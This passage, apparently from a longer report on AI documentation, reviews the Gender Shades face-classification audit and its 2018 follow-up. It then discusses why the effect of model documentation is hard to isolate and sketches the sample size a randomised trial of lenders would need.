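In 2017 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, who also led the work on datasheets, tested commercial software that classifies faces as male or female. They compared products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, maker of Face++, on photographs balanced by sex and skin type. They sent the companies the results in December 2017 and published them with the companies' names in February 2018. The audit became known as Gender Shades.

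*Actionable Auditing* (Buolamwini and Raji, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos. The table shows the difference in error rate, in percentage points, between each product's worst-served and best-served groups. In 2018 the worst-served group was darker-skinned women for every product, and the best-served was lighter-skinned men.

| Company | Named in Gender Shades | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 |
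|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5 |

All three named companies released new versions within seven months. Error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Overall error rates also fell, by 5.7 to 8.3 points, so the companies did not narrow the gap by making the software worse for everyone else. In 2018, Amazon and Kairos, which had not been named, had overall error rates of 8.7% and 6.6%, higher than those of any named company.

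This is the best evidence in this area that disclosure can reduce errors, but Buolamwini and Gebru disclosed something specific, an error rate for each group and each product on the same photographs. Customers could compare suppliers, the companies knew which errors to reduce, and anyone with the photographs could check whether they had done so. A sentence in a model card warning that accuracy "may vary across groups" would not have made any of this possible. The companies also improved their products before Mitchell and colleagues published their proposal for model cards in 2019.

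A requirement to publish a number is not enough if it applies to hardly anyone, as New York's hiring audits showed. Gender Shades had an advantage because its researchers chose the companies, ran the test themselves and didn't need permission to publish.

The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker than it looks. Nobody had tested their products in 2017, so there is no way to tell how much they improved over the same period or to do a difference-in-differences calculation like the one for model downloads. The researchers also picked the two companies for specific reasons rather than at random. Kairos had engaged publicly with the audit, and police forces were using Amazon's software. If the whole industry was getting better at recognising darker-skinned faces, some of the improvement at the named companies would have happened anyway.

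Even if the audit caused the improvement, several parts of it could have been responsible. The companies were told their results privately, then faced coverage in the *New York Times*, and each knew its competitors were in the same position. IBM and Microsoft attributed their progress largely to better training data, which fits the findings of Cowgill and colleagues. Publicity may have motivated the companies to improve their systems, with new data enabling them to do so.

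A company under this kind of pressure can also change the measurement. IBM ran its own version of the test, counting only predictions in which its software was at least 99% confident. It reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, compared with the outside researchers' 17.0%. An audit that aims to change behaviour therefore has to specify how to treat uncertain predictions as well as which metric to use.

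Improvement on one published metric may not extend to related products. A later US government study examined 189 algorithms, most of them for checking whether two photographs show the same person. False positive rates were 10 to 100 times higher for Asian and African American faces than for white faces, depending on the algorithm. A false positive can lead the police to the wrong suspect, which is much more serious than misclassifying someone's sex.

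### Why the effect of a document is hard to isolate

None of these studies isolates the effect of documentation. Amsterdam combined it with consultation, bias tests and a live pilot. The engineers in the experiment received warnings but no datasheets or model cards, and Gender Shades was an audit. The case of the hospital algorithm that predicted medical spending doesn't isolate the effect either, because researchers used patients' health records to expose the problem with its label.

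A before-and-after comparison at a single organisation would be difficult because organisations often start recording errors by group when they start documenting their models, so they have no earlier figures. Amsterdam knew about its caseworkers' biases only because it had decided to build a model and test it properly. A bank that starts documenting its models may report more disparities in the first year simply because it has started measuring them.

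Missing outcomes are an obstacle here too. The lender in the running example could count its approvals before and after it adopted a fuller form, but it could not count its wrongful refusals unless it also approved a small random sample of people it would normally refuse.

A randomised trial could isolate the effect of documentation. A regulator could, for example, randomly assign real lenders the short or long form suggested earlier for an experiment with teams. Both groups would need the same data, auditors and legal duties. The trial would have to be large. Suppose lenders with the short form refuse 20% of applicants who would have repaid, and the long form reduces this to 18%. If each applicant's result were independent, the trial would need about 6,000 such applicants in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

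They are not independent, because one model decides every application at a given lender. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the sample size by:

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of applicants per lender, and ρ measures how much more alike two applicants' results are at the same lender than at different ones. With 1,000 applicants per lender and a ρ of only 0.01, the multiplier is about 11. Each arm of the trial would then need about 66,000 applicants who would have repaid, which means nearly 70 lenders. Adding applicants at the same few lenders would help very little.

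Laws usually impose a duty on everyone at once, which leaves no comparison group. A government introducing a new form for its own agencies could choose at random which agencies start first and measure errors at all of them from the beginning. The agencies still waiting would serve as the comparison group. The researchers would also have to register in advance which errors they meant to compare, because the result can depend on that choice. Reweighting in Amsterdam would have counted as a success by the false positive share but as a failure by the false discovery rate.
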